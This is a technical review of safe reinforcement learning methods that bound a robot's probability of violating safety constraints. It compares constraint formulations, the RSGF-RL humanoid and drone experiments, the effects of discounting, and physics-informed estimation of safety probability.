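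The best action can also depend on whether the robot has already violated the safety requirement. After a violation, the episode counts as unsafe whatever the robot does next, so the best policy under the probability constraint is to pursue only reward from then on. A policy that sees only the current position can't tell whether a violation has already happened. Another weakness is that the constraint does nothing to discourage further violations after the first.

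CMDP algorithms often discount later costs, which weakens the expected-count rule because late violations count less towards the limit. Mestres and colleagues calculate how far the violation probability can then exceed δ. For 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a nominal limit of 5% guarantees only that the violation probability is at most about 8.6%. They also give a stricter cost limit that restores the original guarantee.

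### How much reward the expected-count rule can lose

Let R_prob be the highest expected reward under the probability constraint and R_count the highest under the expected-count rule, both with the same δ. Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues states that

R_count ≤ R_prob ≤ R_count + λ*δT/(T + 1).

Here λ* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier of the expected-count rule when the rule is written as a minimum share of safe steps. It measures how fast the best reward rises as the designer lowers that required share.

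The proof places the probability constraint between two limits on the average share of unsafe steps:

- Any policy with an average share of at most δ/(T + 1) meets the probability constraint, by the union bound.
- Any policy that meets the probability constraint has an average share of at most δ, because at least a fraction 1 − δ of its episodes have no unsafe steps.

So R_prob lies between the best reward under the strict limit and the best reward under the loose one. The two limits differ by δT/(T + 1), and moving from the strict limit to the loose one can raise the best reward by at most λ* times this difference. The theorem assumes that the policy class can represent every possible policy. For a large neural network this holds only approximately, which adds an error term.

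Suppose policy A earns a reward of 10 per episode and a slower route, on which the robot never touches anything, earns 6. With δ = 0.05, the probability constraint allows A in every episode, so R_prob = 10. The expected-count constraint allows A in only a tenth of episodes, so R_count = 6.4. The multiplier λ* is 800, because always using A instead of the slower route adds 4 to the reward and 0.005 to the share of unsafe steps. The theorem therefore bounds R_prob above by 46, which is uninformative because no policy earns more than 10.

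With δ = 0.001, the theorem's bound on the loss is much smaller, at 0.79. R_prob is 6.4 and R_count is 6.008, so the actual loss is about 0.39. The loss disappears as δ approaches zero. Chen and colleagues caution that λ* depends on δ and may be large where safety is hard to achieve.

### Experiments with navigation, landing and Safety Gym

The 2022 experiments used a 10-by-10 map with five round obstacles and a reward equal to minus the squared distance to the goal. Chen and colleagues trained the agent with SPG-REINFORCE and kept λ, the weight on the probability of staying safe, fixed during each run, so it still had to be tuned. With λ = 6, the agent learned a path around the obstacles in 40,000 episodes. When they varied λ from 0.5 to 14, higher values gave more safety and less reward, and the slowest setting needed 2 million episodes.

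In 2023, Chen and colleagues let the loop adjust λ on a similar map, with a safety target of 95%, 250,000 training episodes and five runs per estimator. The average safety over training approached 95% with both estimators, but SPG-Actor-Critic approached it faster and its runs varied less. Its critic was a simple formula with two learned parameters that converts the distance to the nearest obstacle into a probability, so the designers supplied both the obstacle locations and the relevant feature. The formula doesn't include the action, so it can work only if it uses the distance after the robot has moved. A critic that depends only on the current state weights all actions equally, which makes the expected gradient zero.

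On average over training, λ settled at about 20 with SPG-REINFORCE and about 10 with SPG-Actor-Critic. This difference suggests that the critic was biased, because the optimal λ is a property of the task, and two unbiased estimators that both find the optimum should agree on it. Alternatively, the two methods may have reached different local optima.

The fairest comparison of the probability constraint with step counting again used fixed weights. The researchers trained policies with a range of weights on either the safety probability or the average share of safe steps, and measured each policy over 500 episodes. At equal measured safety, the policies trained on the probability earned more reward overall. The result was the same on a second map with one large obstacle, where the policy had only 16 adjustable numbers. The bound from Theorem 1 shrank as safety approached 100% on the first map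 but not on the second.

A further test used Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft must touch down gently. The constraint was to keep the speed below 0.9 for the whole flight, again with a target of 95%. Each method produced ten policies, and each policy flew 200 test episodes:

| Training method | Episodes safe throughout |
| --- | --- |
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Limit on average unsafe behaviour | 89.0% |
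| SPG-REINFORCE | 93.3% |
| SPG-Actor-Critic | 95.3% |

SPG-REINFORCE earned about the same reward as the policies trained with an average limit, and SPG-Actor-Critic came close to the reward of the unconstrained agent. These results support the method but not Theorem 1. By the union bound, a policy that meets the expected-count rule for δ = 0.05 is safe in at least 95% of episodes. The policies trained with an average limit were safe in 89.0% of episodes, so on average they did not meet that rule, and the comparison cannot show how much reward an agent loses by following it.

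On two Safety Gym navigation tasks, SPG-Actor-Critic was safer and earned higher rewards than a Lagrangian method with an average limit. Its safety score was 94.3% against 89.4% on PointGoal1, and 99.1% against 89.4% on CarGoal1. However, these scores may not be the percentage of episodes that were safe from start to finish. The results cover ten policies with five evaluations each, or 50 evaluations. If each evaluation was one episode, that percentage would have to be a multiple of 2%, and none of the reported scores is.

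### A bonus for several safe steps in a row

Chen and Paternain (2024) acknowledge in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the gradient estimate in the earlier work is so noisy that the method struggles in long episodes. Their generalised safe RL (GSRL) is meant as a compromise between the probability of staying safe and the number of safe steps, controlled by a number N. At each step, the agent gets a bonus of λ if the current state and the N states before it were all safe. With N = 0, it gets the bonus for every safe step, and with N = T, it gets a single bonus at the end if the whole episode was safe.

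Policies A and B from the earlier example show what N changes. Policy B clips something for one step in every other episode. If no violation falls near the start or end of the 100-step episode, the average bonus that each policy loses is:

| | N = 0 | N = 5 | N = T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 0.5λ | 0.55λ | 0.01λ |
| Policy B | 0.5λ | 3λ | 0.5λ |

With N = 0, both policies earn the same bonus. With N = 5, the agent loses six bonuses for a single unsafe step and 55 for a 50-step violation, so B loses more than five times as much as A. The agent still gets feedback at nearly every step.

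Chen and Paternain also prove that GSRL can guarantee (1 − δ)-safety for every N, by applying the union bound to windows of N + 1 consecutive steps. If the expected number of windows with an unsafe step is at most δ, so is the violation probability. They argue that a larger N brings the constraint closer to the true probability, but in the table this doesn't hold for small N. With N = 5, policy A averages 0.55 windows with an unsafe step, more than its 0.5 unsafe steps, so the constraint is slightly stricter on A than counting unsafe steps. On B it is six times stricter. However, the training algorithm doesn't enforce this constraint. It updates λ according to whether the whole episode was safe, as Safe Primal-Dual does, and uses the windows only for the bonus.

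The experiments used Bullet-Safety-Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a ball or a car must run down a lane, drive in a circle or reach targets without hitting obstacles. Episodes had a horizon of 200 steps, the safety target was 95% and training lasted 3,000 iterations. The underlying RL algorithm was PPO except for the car's reaching task, which used another algorithm, TD3. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the share of episodes that were safe throughout:

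| Task | Step count (N = 0) | GSRL (N = 5) | Whole episode (N = T) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball, run | 373.8; 60% | 379.9; 87% | 3.1; 61% |
| Ball, circle | 103.3; 63% | 142.9; 84% | 18.1; 81% |
| Ball, reach | 0.93; 66% | 1.48; 80% | −0.66; 76% |
| Car, run | 240.7; 56% | 230.3; 88% | 71.2; 87% |
| Car, circle | 54.9; 75% | 63.7; 82% | 26.9; 96% |
| Car, reach | 1.18; 89% | 1.69; 88% | 0.01; 97% |

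GSRL earned more reward and was safer than training on the step count on four of the six tasks. On the car's running task it earned slightly less reward but was much safer, and on the car's reaching task it was one percentage point less safe. Training on the whole-episode indicator earned far less reward on every task, which fits the explanation that its signal is too sparse and noisy.

But GSRL missed the 95% target on every task, with violation rates of 12–20% against a limit of 5%. Only whole-episode training met the target, on two tasks, and its reward on one of them was close to zero. Chen and Paternain's error margins measure fluctuations at the end of training rather than differences between training runs, so it is unclear how repeatable the results are.

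Mestres and colleagues, working independently, also found that the whole-episode indicator tended to stall learning, possibly because it is so sparse. In their robot experiments, they instead used a smoothed version of the expected-count rule.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Chen and colleagues prove that, averaged over all training rounds in the long run, the safety probability is at least 1 − δ and the expected reward is at least R_prob − η(1 − δ)²/2 − ε. With the step size from the navigation experiment (η = 0.002) and δ = 0.05, the middle term is only 0.0009. The proof assumes an idealised loop in which the algorithm keeps improving the policy in each round until its combined score for reward and safety is within ε of the best possible one. It also assumes that some policy is strictly safer than the limit. In their experiments, the algorithm updated the policy only once per round,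 so the theorems do not cover the trained policies.

An individual policy can exceed a risk limit that is met on average over rounds. The two-route robot met its 2% limit on average, but its risk kept switching between 1% and 5%. An engineer could achieve the average risk by saving the policy from every round and picking one at random at the start of each episode, but this is impractical for large networks.

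Cordiano and colleagues claim a stronger result for systems with a known model: a similar loop converges to a single deterministic policy that meets the violation limit. However, their proof relies on the violation probabilities converging from round to round, which they don't show. For the two-route robot, these probabilities never converge, and no deterministic choice of route would give the optimal mixture.

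None of these results guarantees that the agent stays safe during training. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that primal-dual algorithms, which include this loop, do not guarantee that the agent meets its constraints while it learns.

The trained network also has no safety guarantee, because neither the final value of λ nor the gradient formula bounds its violation probability. In the GSRL experiments, policies trained for a 5% limit violated safety in up to 20% of episodes, which became clear only when the unsafe episodes were counted.

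## The 2026 humanoid and drone experiments: constrained updates against tuned penalties

In a primal-dual training loop, the penalty weight λ rises only after the agent has broken its limit. Mestres and colleagues instead test every change to the network's parameters before making it. They used this method, robust safe gradient flow RL (RSGF-RL), to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, then ran them on real hardware.

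### How the update limits each step

Let J be the expected reward and V the violation probability minus δ, so that a policy meets the limit when V ≤ 0. An ordinary policy-gradient method moves the network's weights in the direction ∇J. RSGF-RL looks for the direction ξ that is closest to ∇J among those that satisfy

αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0.

It then adds hξ to the weights, where h is the step size. The designer chooses the positive numbers α and β. If ∇J already satisfies the inequality, the algorithm uses it unchanged.

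The product ∇V·ξ is the rate at which V should change along ξ. Without the β term, the inequality would require this rate to be at most −αV. If V is negative, one update may then use up at most a fraction αh of the room left below the limit. If V is positive, the update must remove at least that fraction of the excess.

The β term is needed to cover the error in the linear prediction of V. If L is the fastest rate at which ∇V can change, a step of hξ can raise V by up to (L/2)h²‖ξ‖² more than predicted. The β term provides a margin of (β/2)h‖ξ‖², which is enough when h < β/L. If h is also below 1/α and the algorithm knows V and its gradient exactly, every update from a policy that meets the limit gives another policy that meets it.

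In the two-route example, let x be the share of trips on the short route and treat x as the only weight. With δ = 0.02, V is 0.04x − 0.01, which is linear, so β can be close to zero. With αh = 0.1, each update closes a tenth of the gap between x and the best value, 0.25. A robot that starts on the long route reaches x = 0.16 after ten updates and 0.249 after fifty, and its risk never exceeds 2%. If the short route earns 20 instead of 10, x follows the same path, whereas that change made a fixed penalty weight of 200 fail.

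The method still contains a penalty weight, but the algorithm calculates it. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, give a formula that for a single constraint becomes

ξ = (∇J − u∇V)/(1 + βu).

The number u plays the role of λ, and the algorithm recomputes it at every update. When x reaches 0.25 in the route example, u is 100 with the old rewards and 350 with the new ones. An engineer would otherwise have to find these thresholds by trial and error.

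If a policy is far over its limit, there may be no direction that satisfies the inequality. This happens when V exceeds ‖∇V‖²/(2αβ). The algorithm then ignores the reward and moves along −∇V/β, which lowers the risk.

### Two earlier versions

The method grew out of two papers from 2025. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced a version that learns only from episodes of the current policy. "Anytime" means that engineers can stop training at any point and still have a safe policy. The off-policy version can handle several constraints and reuse episodes from earlier policies. It weights each old episode by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. These weights can vary widely. If the new policy makes each of 51 actions 10% more likely, the weight is 1.1 to the power of 51, or about 129.

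Mestres and colleagues tested the off-policy version in a simulated floor plan with obstacles, using 1,500 updates of 100 episodes each and five training runs. Both versions outperformed CPO and either stayed safe throughout training or recovered from an unsafe start. Reusing old episodes helped little until the researchers clipped the correction weights to between 0.8 and 1.2, which reduced the number of updates needed. In a second task, where a cart had to balance a pole without hitting a wall, CPO also stayed safe, so the new method's advantage was a higher reward.

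However, clipping biases the estimates. The safety theorems in both 2025 papers require unbiased estimates, so they do not cover the best-performing version. The 2026 paper extends the theory to biased estimates, which is necessary for using PPO.

### What the safety theorem promises

In practice the algorithm has to estimate V and its gradient from episodes. Proposition 2 of Mestres and colleagues bounds the damage that the errors can do. Suppose the algorithm makes K updates with a constant step size and runs N independent episodes for each. If N is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − Kp, every policy from the start of training to the end satisfies

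V_t ≤ Π_t V_0 + (1 − Π_t)m, where Π_t = (1 − αh)ᵗ.

V_0 belongs to the starting policy and V_t to the policy after t updates. The number p is the chance of misleading estimates at any one update. If the starting policy meets the limit, all later ones exceed it by at most the margin m. If it doesn't, its excess shrinks by a fraction αh per update until only the margin is left. The margin is

m = b + ε + (√d·b′ + ε)² / (2α(β − Lh)).

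Here b is the bias of the estimate of V, b′ the largest bias in any component of the gradient, d the number of weights in the network and ε the sampling error that the designer accepts. Running more episodes reduces ε but not b or b′. A designer who wants to keep to δ exactly can tighten the limit by m in advance, but only if m is smaller than δ.

The required number of episodes per update is the larger of

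2B² ln(4/p)/ε² and 2dB′² ln(4d/p)/ε²,

where B and B′ are the largest values that one episode can contribute to the estimates of V and of a gradient component. Extra confidence costs little because p is inside the logarithm. Halving ε quadruples the number of episodes. The size of the network matters most, since the number of episodes grows slightly faster than d.

For the drone, the paper's settings work out at about 4,000 updates. The drone's network has three hidden layers of 256 units, with about 131,000 weights between these layers alone. Suppose B and B′ are both 1, ε is 0.01, the designer wants 99% confidence over the whole of training, and the estimates have no bias:

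| Weights in the policy | Episodes needed per update |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 290,000 |
| 16 | 5.5 million |
| 131,000 | 68 billion |

The actual training used the equivalent of about 200 full episodes per update and 790,000 in total. One update that followed the bound would need about 86,000 times that total.

Even with 68 billion episodes, the theorem's guarantee would be sensitive to small gradient biases. With the drone's values of α = 0.1 and β = 1, and with Lh small, the margin is 0.0105, so a 5% limit on episodes with violations becomes roughly 6%. But a bias of just 0.001 in each gradient component raises the margin to about 0.7 and the limit to 75%.

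The humanoid settings give even weaker guarantees because α is only 0.00002. With ε = 0.01 and no bias, the last term of the margin is 2.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take 250 times as many episodes. The small α also makes the guaranteed recovery very slow. With h = 0.5, Π_t is still 0.94 after the roughly 6,000 updates used for squatting, so an unsafe starting policy is only guaranteed to lose 6% of its excess risk. If the estimates were exact, a policy that starts with no violations and a limit of 10% could reach a risk of only about 0.6% by the end of training, leaving most of its permitted risk unused.

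A separate theorem about the reward shows that training keeps returning to policies where, to a first approximation, no small change in the weights would increase the reward without breaking the constraint. The approximation gets worse when the estimates are biased or noisy, and such a policy may be only a local optimum.

### A filter on PPO's steps

In the robot experiments, RSGF-RL works as a filter around ordinary PPO:

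1. Thousands of simulated robots run in parallel for 24 or 32 steps with the current policy.
2. The algorithm estimates V and ∇V from their safety costs, with the help of a critic.
3. PPO makes its usual 20 small updates to a copy of the network. The total change in the weights, divided by h, takes the place of ∇J.
4. If this change satisfies the inequality, the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise it computes the nearest direction that does and halves the step up to four times if the policy would change too much.

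The constraint in step 2 isn't the violation probability itself. Because the whole-episode indicator tended to stall learning, Mestres and colleagues used a smoothed cost for each step. For an episode with states 0 to T, an unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T + 1). A safe state earns a small credit of

(δ/(T + 1)) × (1 − e^(−z)),

where z is a measure of how far the state is from danger. The expected discounted total of costs minus credits must be at most zero. For the humanoid, with 500 steps and δ = 10%, the largest credit is 0.0002 per step, so one unsafe step cancels the credit from ten entire episodes. Without smoothing, every safe state would earn the full credit. The smoothing makes the constraint stricter and gives the agent a reason to keep its distance from danger before anything goes wrong.

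### Walking, squatting, crawling and flying

The humanoid was a Unitree G1, a commercial two-legged robot, and the drone was a Crazyflie, a small quadcopter. The researchers trained all policies in simulation, in ten-second episodes. They varied conditions such as friction, sensor errors and command delays so that the policies could cope with differences between simulation and reality. Each method had five training runs per task.

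| Task | Safe set | δ | Comparison methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G1, walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, roll within 20° and pitch within 29° of upright, centre of pressure within the area spanned by the feet | 10% | PPO |
| G1, squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high | 10% | PPO, PPO with several penalty weights, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO |
| G1, crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high | 10% | PPO |
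| Crazyflie, flying to changing targets | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 5% | PPO with safety penalties |

The experiments measured safety as the share of episodes with at least one violation, which is the right quantity even though training used a substitute for it. The paper plots the results over the course of training rather than reporting final percentages.

In the walking task, RSGF-RL had far fewer violations than PPO and eventually earned about the same reward. It also learned to squat and crawl within the height limits, which PPO violated. PPO was an easy baseline to beat because it had no explicit term for the safe set. For crawling, the researchers lowered the height limit from 0.3 m to 0.2 m during training. Proposition 2 covers the updates under one fixed limit but not the changes between limits.

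Squatting is the most informative task because its baselines include methods designed for safety. RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and earned more reward. PPO-Lagrangian earned almost the same reward as RSGF-RL but was less safe. PPO with a fixed penalty matched RSGF-RL on both safety and reward when the penalty weight was well tuned.

The drone had to fly to a target that changed every five seconds while avoiding a varying number of obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The PPO agent received penalties for colliding, entering the 0.1 m safety margin and being on course to enter it within half a second. It still gave up safety for a higher reward. RSGF-RL kept its violation rate low throughout training and achieved a comparable return on the task. Larger penalties made PPO's training unstable, although Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have made PPO safer.

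On the real drone, the trained policy dodged approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena. The humanoid policies also transferred to the physical robot without further training. The paper gives no failure rates for the hardware, so these runs show that the policies work outside simulation but not whether they meet a 5% or 10% limit.

### What replaces the penalty weight

The squatting result suggests that RSGF-RL's main advantage over a fixed penalty is that it needs less tuning, not that it produces a better final policy. Mestres and colleagues say that the right penalty weight depends heavily on the task and that they know of no clear way to choose it in advance. Their published sweep covers only squatting, so it can't show how the right weight changes between tasks. *CRAX*, a benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, provides stronger evidence, since a fixed penalty met the limit on most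 of its easiest tasks but few of its hardest.

Each extra weight that an engineer tries requires another full training run, which for squatting means about 590 million simulated steps. RSGF-RL avoids these extra runs only if its own settings carry over from task to task. According to the paper, α, β and h needed little tuning in the drone experiment, but α was 5,000 times as large as for the humanoid, and h was 0.15 instead of 0.5. The designers also had to choose the function z. For the drone, z is the smaller of 6 times the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle's safety margin and 10 times the distance to the arena's safety margin. An engineer with a new robot would have to choose these numbers again, and the paper does not test how much the results depend on them.

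The comparison with other constrained methods is also narrow, covering CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on one task with one published group of settings each. PPO-Lagrangian started with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.05 for λ, and different values might have made it safer.

### What discounting does to the bound

A policy that meets the smoothed cost constraint would also meet the probability limit if late violations counted as much as early ones, by the union bound. The paper's constraint uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which its authors found to work better in practice. Their Proposition 4 calculates what this does to the guarantee. Discounting multiplies the cost of a violation at step t by γᵗ. The weight is smallest at the last step, so dividing by γᵀ gives a bound that holds whenever the violations occur:

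P(any violation) ≤ κδ, where κ = (1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ)γᵀ).

For γ = 0.99, the factor κ grows rapidly with the length of the episode:

| Steps in an episode | κ | Nominal δ needed to guarantee 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.7 | 2.9% |
| 500 | 29.9 | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 2,293 | 0.002% |

The humanoid chooses an action 50 times a second, so its ten-second episodes have 500 steps. The safety probability is then guaranteed to be at least 1 − 29.9δ. At δ = 5% this bound is already negative, so it guarantees nothing, and the humanoid experiments used δ = 10%. The drone's episodes have 1,000 steps, which makes the bound even weaker.

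Without the smoothing, the discounted constraint can accept an unsafe policy, so the problem is more than a loose proof. At δ = 10%, a humanoid that breaks its height limit for one step in every episode satisfies the constraint as long as that step always falls within the last 2.2 seconds, even though its violation probability is 100%.

Dividing the allowance δ/(T + 1) by κ restores the original guarantee but makes the humanoid's allowance 30 times smaller. The off-policy paper by Mestres and colleagues contains an earlier form of this correction, printed with a plus sign where there should be a minus. With the plus sign, every step has a positive cost, so no policy can satisfy the constraint.

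The robots' training probably avoided the worst of this problem because it didn't discount from the start of the episode. The algorithm added up costs over segments of 24 or 32 steps, which could begin at any point in an episode. If the simulated robots were spread evenly across their ten-second episodes, a late violation counted about as much as an early one, and the algorithm enforced something close to the undiscounted rule. That rule implies the probability limit if the estimates are accurate and episodes run to full length.

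Mestres and colleagues list further gaps between their theory and their experiments. They ran fewer episodes than Proposition 2 requires and used larger step sizes than their theorems allow. The learned critics, PPO's repeated small updates and a missing discount factor in the gradient all add bias that they have not tightly bounded. They also describe their safety guarantees as loose compared with the safety the robots achieved. The low violation rates are therefore simulation results. The theorem gives a reason to expect the update to help, but it does not certify any of the trained policies.

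## Value functions that equal the safety probability

The gradient methods described so far use one number, the safety probability of the current policy over a whole episode. Many RL algorithms learn a value function, which gives the expected total reward from each state onwards. If this total is 1 for a safe episode and 0 for any other, the value function gives the safety probability from each state. A standard algorithm can then learn this probability and the safest action in each state.

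### A single reward for finishing safely

Hoshino and Nakahira (2024), in *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation*, define a reinforcement learning problem whose state includes the remaining time, written here as a number of steps h. The robot receives an undiscounted reward of 1 if it is still safe at the last step, and the episode ends without a reward if it leaves the safe set earlier. They prove that the value of any policy equals its safety probability, so the policy with the highest value is the safest.

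Let V(s, h) be the highest achievable probability of staying safe from state s with h steps to go. Then

- V(s, h) = 0 if s is unsafe,
- V(s, 0) = 1 if s is safe,
- V(s, h) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, h − 1) otherwise, where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

The last line is a Bellman recursion, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it.

Suppose the warehouse robot is at a junction with two steps to go. It can squeeze through a gap into a narrow aisle, with a 1% risk of a collision, or turn onto the open floor, with a 2% risk. The safest next action has a 5% risk from the aisle and a 1% risk from the open floor, so the values with one step to go are 0.95 in the aisle and 0.99 on the open floor. With two steps to go, the gap gives 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 and the turn gives 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702. The robot should turn, and V(junction, 2)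 = 0.9702. With only one step to go, it should take the gap, because 0.99 is more than 0.98. The safest action can depend on the remaining time h, so h has to be part of the state.

Hoshino and Nakahira point out that taking logarithms, which engineers often do to turn a product into a sum, fails here. The logarithm of the safety probability is a sum with one term per step, but each term depends on the probability of a safe step given that all earlier steps were safe, which no reward computed from the current state alone can provide.

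Without a time limit, the recursion becomes V(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). Its intended solution is 1 − β(s), where β(s) is the minimum violation probability, which some shields use to block risky actions. But the recursion has other solutions. If the robot stays safely parked in a charging bay forever, the recursion there reduces to V(bay) = V(bay), which any number satisfies. A learning algorithm that starts with an estimate of 0.3 for the bay will never correct it to 1. A time limit prevents this, because every calculation ends at V(s, 0) = 1 or at an unsafe state.

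### What a discount factor does to a safety critic

Most RL software discounts by default. A discounted safety critic typically estimates the expected value of γᵗ, where t is the number of steps until the first violation, and counts an episode without a violation as 0. The critic in SORL, the reward-reshaping method by Honari and colleagues, is one example. The table shows how much of a failure's probability such a critic counts:

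| Steps until the failure | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

Discounting can also reverse the safety ranking of two actions. Suppose one action has a 10% chance of causing a collision 100 steps later, and another has a 4% chance of causing one at the next step. With γ = 0.99, the critic's values are 0.037 and 0.040, so the first action looks safer, although it is two and a half times as likely to cause a collision.

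With discounting, the critic estimates the probability of a violation before a random stopping time, because a discount factor of γ is equivalent to ending the episode with probability 1 − γ after every step. For γ = 0.99, this stopping time comes after 100 steps on average. A designer who has set a violation limit for 500-step episodes can't compare that limit directly with the critic's output, because the true probability of a violation within 500 steps can be up to about 152 times the output.

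How much discounting distorts the values depends on when the reward is given. In Hoshino and Nakahira's setup, every safe episode earns its reward at the same step, so a discount factor γ would multiply all values with h steps to go by γʰ. The ranking of actions would not change, and dividing by γʰ would recover the undiscounted values.

### Hamilton–Jacobi learning: a safety margin instead of a probability

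Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability analysis is a worst-case method from control theory. The designer supplies a margin g(s), such as the distance to the nearest shelf, which is negative in unsafe states. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur under the best control and the most harmful disturbances. If the value is at least zero, the controller can stay safe for ever.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, explain why learning algorithms add a discount factor to this calculation as well. Without one, the update is not a contraction, meaning that it doesn't shrink the difference between two estimates by a fixed factor each time. The discounted version is

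V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{g(s), best worst-case expected V(s′)}.

The discount factor can change the sign of the value. Suppose a robot has a margin of 1 for the next k steps and then an unavoidable collision, after which the margin is −1 forever. The equation gives V = 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, V is positive whenever the collision is at least 69 steps away, so a state 100 steps before the collision has a value of about 0.27 and counts as safe. Rao and colleagues therefore interpret the sign as a test of safety only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

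Averaging V over random next states, as the equation does, causes a separate problem. If the next state has a value of 1 with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%, the average is 0.8. The current state then counts as safe despite a 10% chance of a collision. The sign of V can rule out violations only if the action and the disturbance together determine the next state, or if the disturbance includes every possible random outcome.

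HJ methods traditionally produce a safety filter that overrides a separate task policy. Rao and colleagues instead learn one joint value for both safety and the task. Apart from small correction terms, the joint value of an action is either the reward plus the future joint value or the safety value of the current policy, whichever is smaller. The agent therefore gains nothing from extra reward once the joint value reaches the safety value.

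Comparing rewards with margins requires a common scale, so the method includes a function that converts margins to the scale of rewards. If the converted margins are too small, the cap applies almost everywhere and the agent mostly maximises its distance from danger. The right conversion therefore depends on the task, much as a penalty weight does.

The safety value also changes abruptly whenever the preferred action changes, so the combined update may not be a contraction even with a discount factor. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value much faster than the joint value, and they prove convergence for finite problems. The proof does not apply to their tests with neural networks under adversarial disturbances, in which they report near-zero violations.

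### How physics helps with a reward of 0 or 1

To estimate a probability rather than a worst case, the agent has to learn from the single reward at the end of each episode. This signal is as sparse as the whole-episode indicator that tended to stall the gradient methods. Engineers can't calculate V on a grid instead, because with 100 values for each of a car's 15 state variables, the grid would have 10³⁰ cells.

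Hoshino and Nakahira's method, physics-informed RL, adds knowledge of how the machine moves. In continuous time, let f(x, a) be the velocity of the state x under action a, and let σ be the strength of the random noise. Over a short time Δt, the state moves by f Δt plus noise with variance σ²Δt. Putting this into the Bellman recursion, expanding V to first order in Δt and cancelling the common terms gives, for a single state variable,

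∂V/∂h = max_a [f(x, a) ∂V/∂x + ½σ² ∂²V/∂x²].

This is a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation. The first term in the brackets is the effect of steering towards safer or more dangerous states. The second is the effect of noise, which lowers the safety probability where V curves downwards, because a random step towards danger then reduces V more than an equal step away from danger increases it. The boundary conditions are V = 1 inside the safe set when no time remains and V = 0 on the set's edge at all times.

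These two conditions contradict each other where time runs out exactly at the edge. Hoshino and Nakahira therefore replace the jump from 1 to 0 with a ramp of width ε just inside the edge. This slightly underestimates the safety probability, but the error disappears as ε approaches zero.

The learning algorithm is a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a standard method in which a neural network Q estimates the value of each action in each state. Its training loss has three parts:

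L = L_data + w·L_equation + μ·L_boundary.

The first term is the usual DQN loss, the squared difference between Q and a target computed from the next state that the agent observed. The second is the squared error in the HJB equation at randomly chosen states. The agent doesn't have to visit these states, because software can calculate the required derivatives of the network exactly. The third is the squared error in the boundary conditions. It supplies the correct values at the boundary without requiring any collisions, and the HJB equation carries this information into the interior.

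The weights w and μ need tuning, but unlike a penalty weight they don't change which policy is best. The true safety probability satisfies the equation and the boundary conditions as well as the Bellman recursion, so w and μ affect only whether training finds it.

The method requires the engineer to know f and σ. The theorem behind it also assumes that noise acts on every state variable. A car does not strictly meet this condition, because its position changes only through its speed and direction.

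### From a small test problem to a drifting car

Hoshino and Nakahira first tested the method on an unstable system with two state variables, one of which had to stay between −1 and 1 for 2 time units. The network had three layers of 32 units, and w was 0.01. Over eight runs, the plain DQN often failed to find a safe policy, while the physics-informed version found one and improved faster early in training. The physics-informed version learned about as fast as a DQN with an extra reward for staying away from the edge of the safe range. Designers normally have to create such a reward for each task.

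The equation also helped the network predict safety for longer episodes than it was trained on. Training on episodes of length 1.5 or 1 still gave accurate safety probabilities for length 2, and shorter episodes meant fewer violations during training. Without the equation, shortening the episodes made the estimates worse. With it, shorter episodes required smaller values of w, 0.005 and 0.003, because larger ones made training unstable.

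*Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning* (Hoshino, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car entered a corner of a racing circuit at 30 m/s (108 km/h), already sliding at an angle of 20 to 25 degrees and turning at 50 to 70 degrees per second. The road was about 20 m wide, and the safe set contained all positions within 8 m of the centre line. The agent chose among five steering angles and five throttle settings, and its only reward was a 1 for staying in the safe set.

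Earlier drifting controllers usually followed a reference path or a target slide that engineers worked out in advance. Here the agent learned to drift because drifting kept the car on the road. The selected agent took the corner from 20 starting conditions without hitting the edge of the track.

These 20 runs are weak evidence about the failure rate. A policy that fails 10% of the time would still complete all 20 without failing about 12% of the time. Hoshino and colleagues also chose this agent, saved after 90,000 episodes, because it behaved best in such simulations. Training depended heavily on the learning rate. At 0.00005, the best of four settings, a few runs ended with a reward of zero, and the published curve excludes them. At 0.00002, six of the eight runs failed.

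The experiment also shows that an agent maximising only safety has no incentive to drive. A parked car never leaves the road, so Hoshino and colleagues had to build the task into the list of actions by excluding throttle settings below 0.6. A policy that maximises the safety probability is therefore more useful as a backup controller or a measure of risk than as the main policy of a delivery robot.

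### Why a learned probability is not a proof

The drifting agents' estimates may not have been accurate. In a gentler test, the car had to stay within 1 m of the lane's centre at 5 to 15 m/s. The estimated safety probability was close to 1 in the middle of the lane and fell towards the edges and at higher speeds, as it should. But the estimates differed between agents, and Hoshino and colleagues left checking their accuracy to future work.

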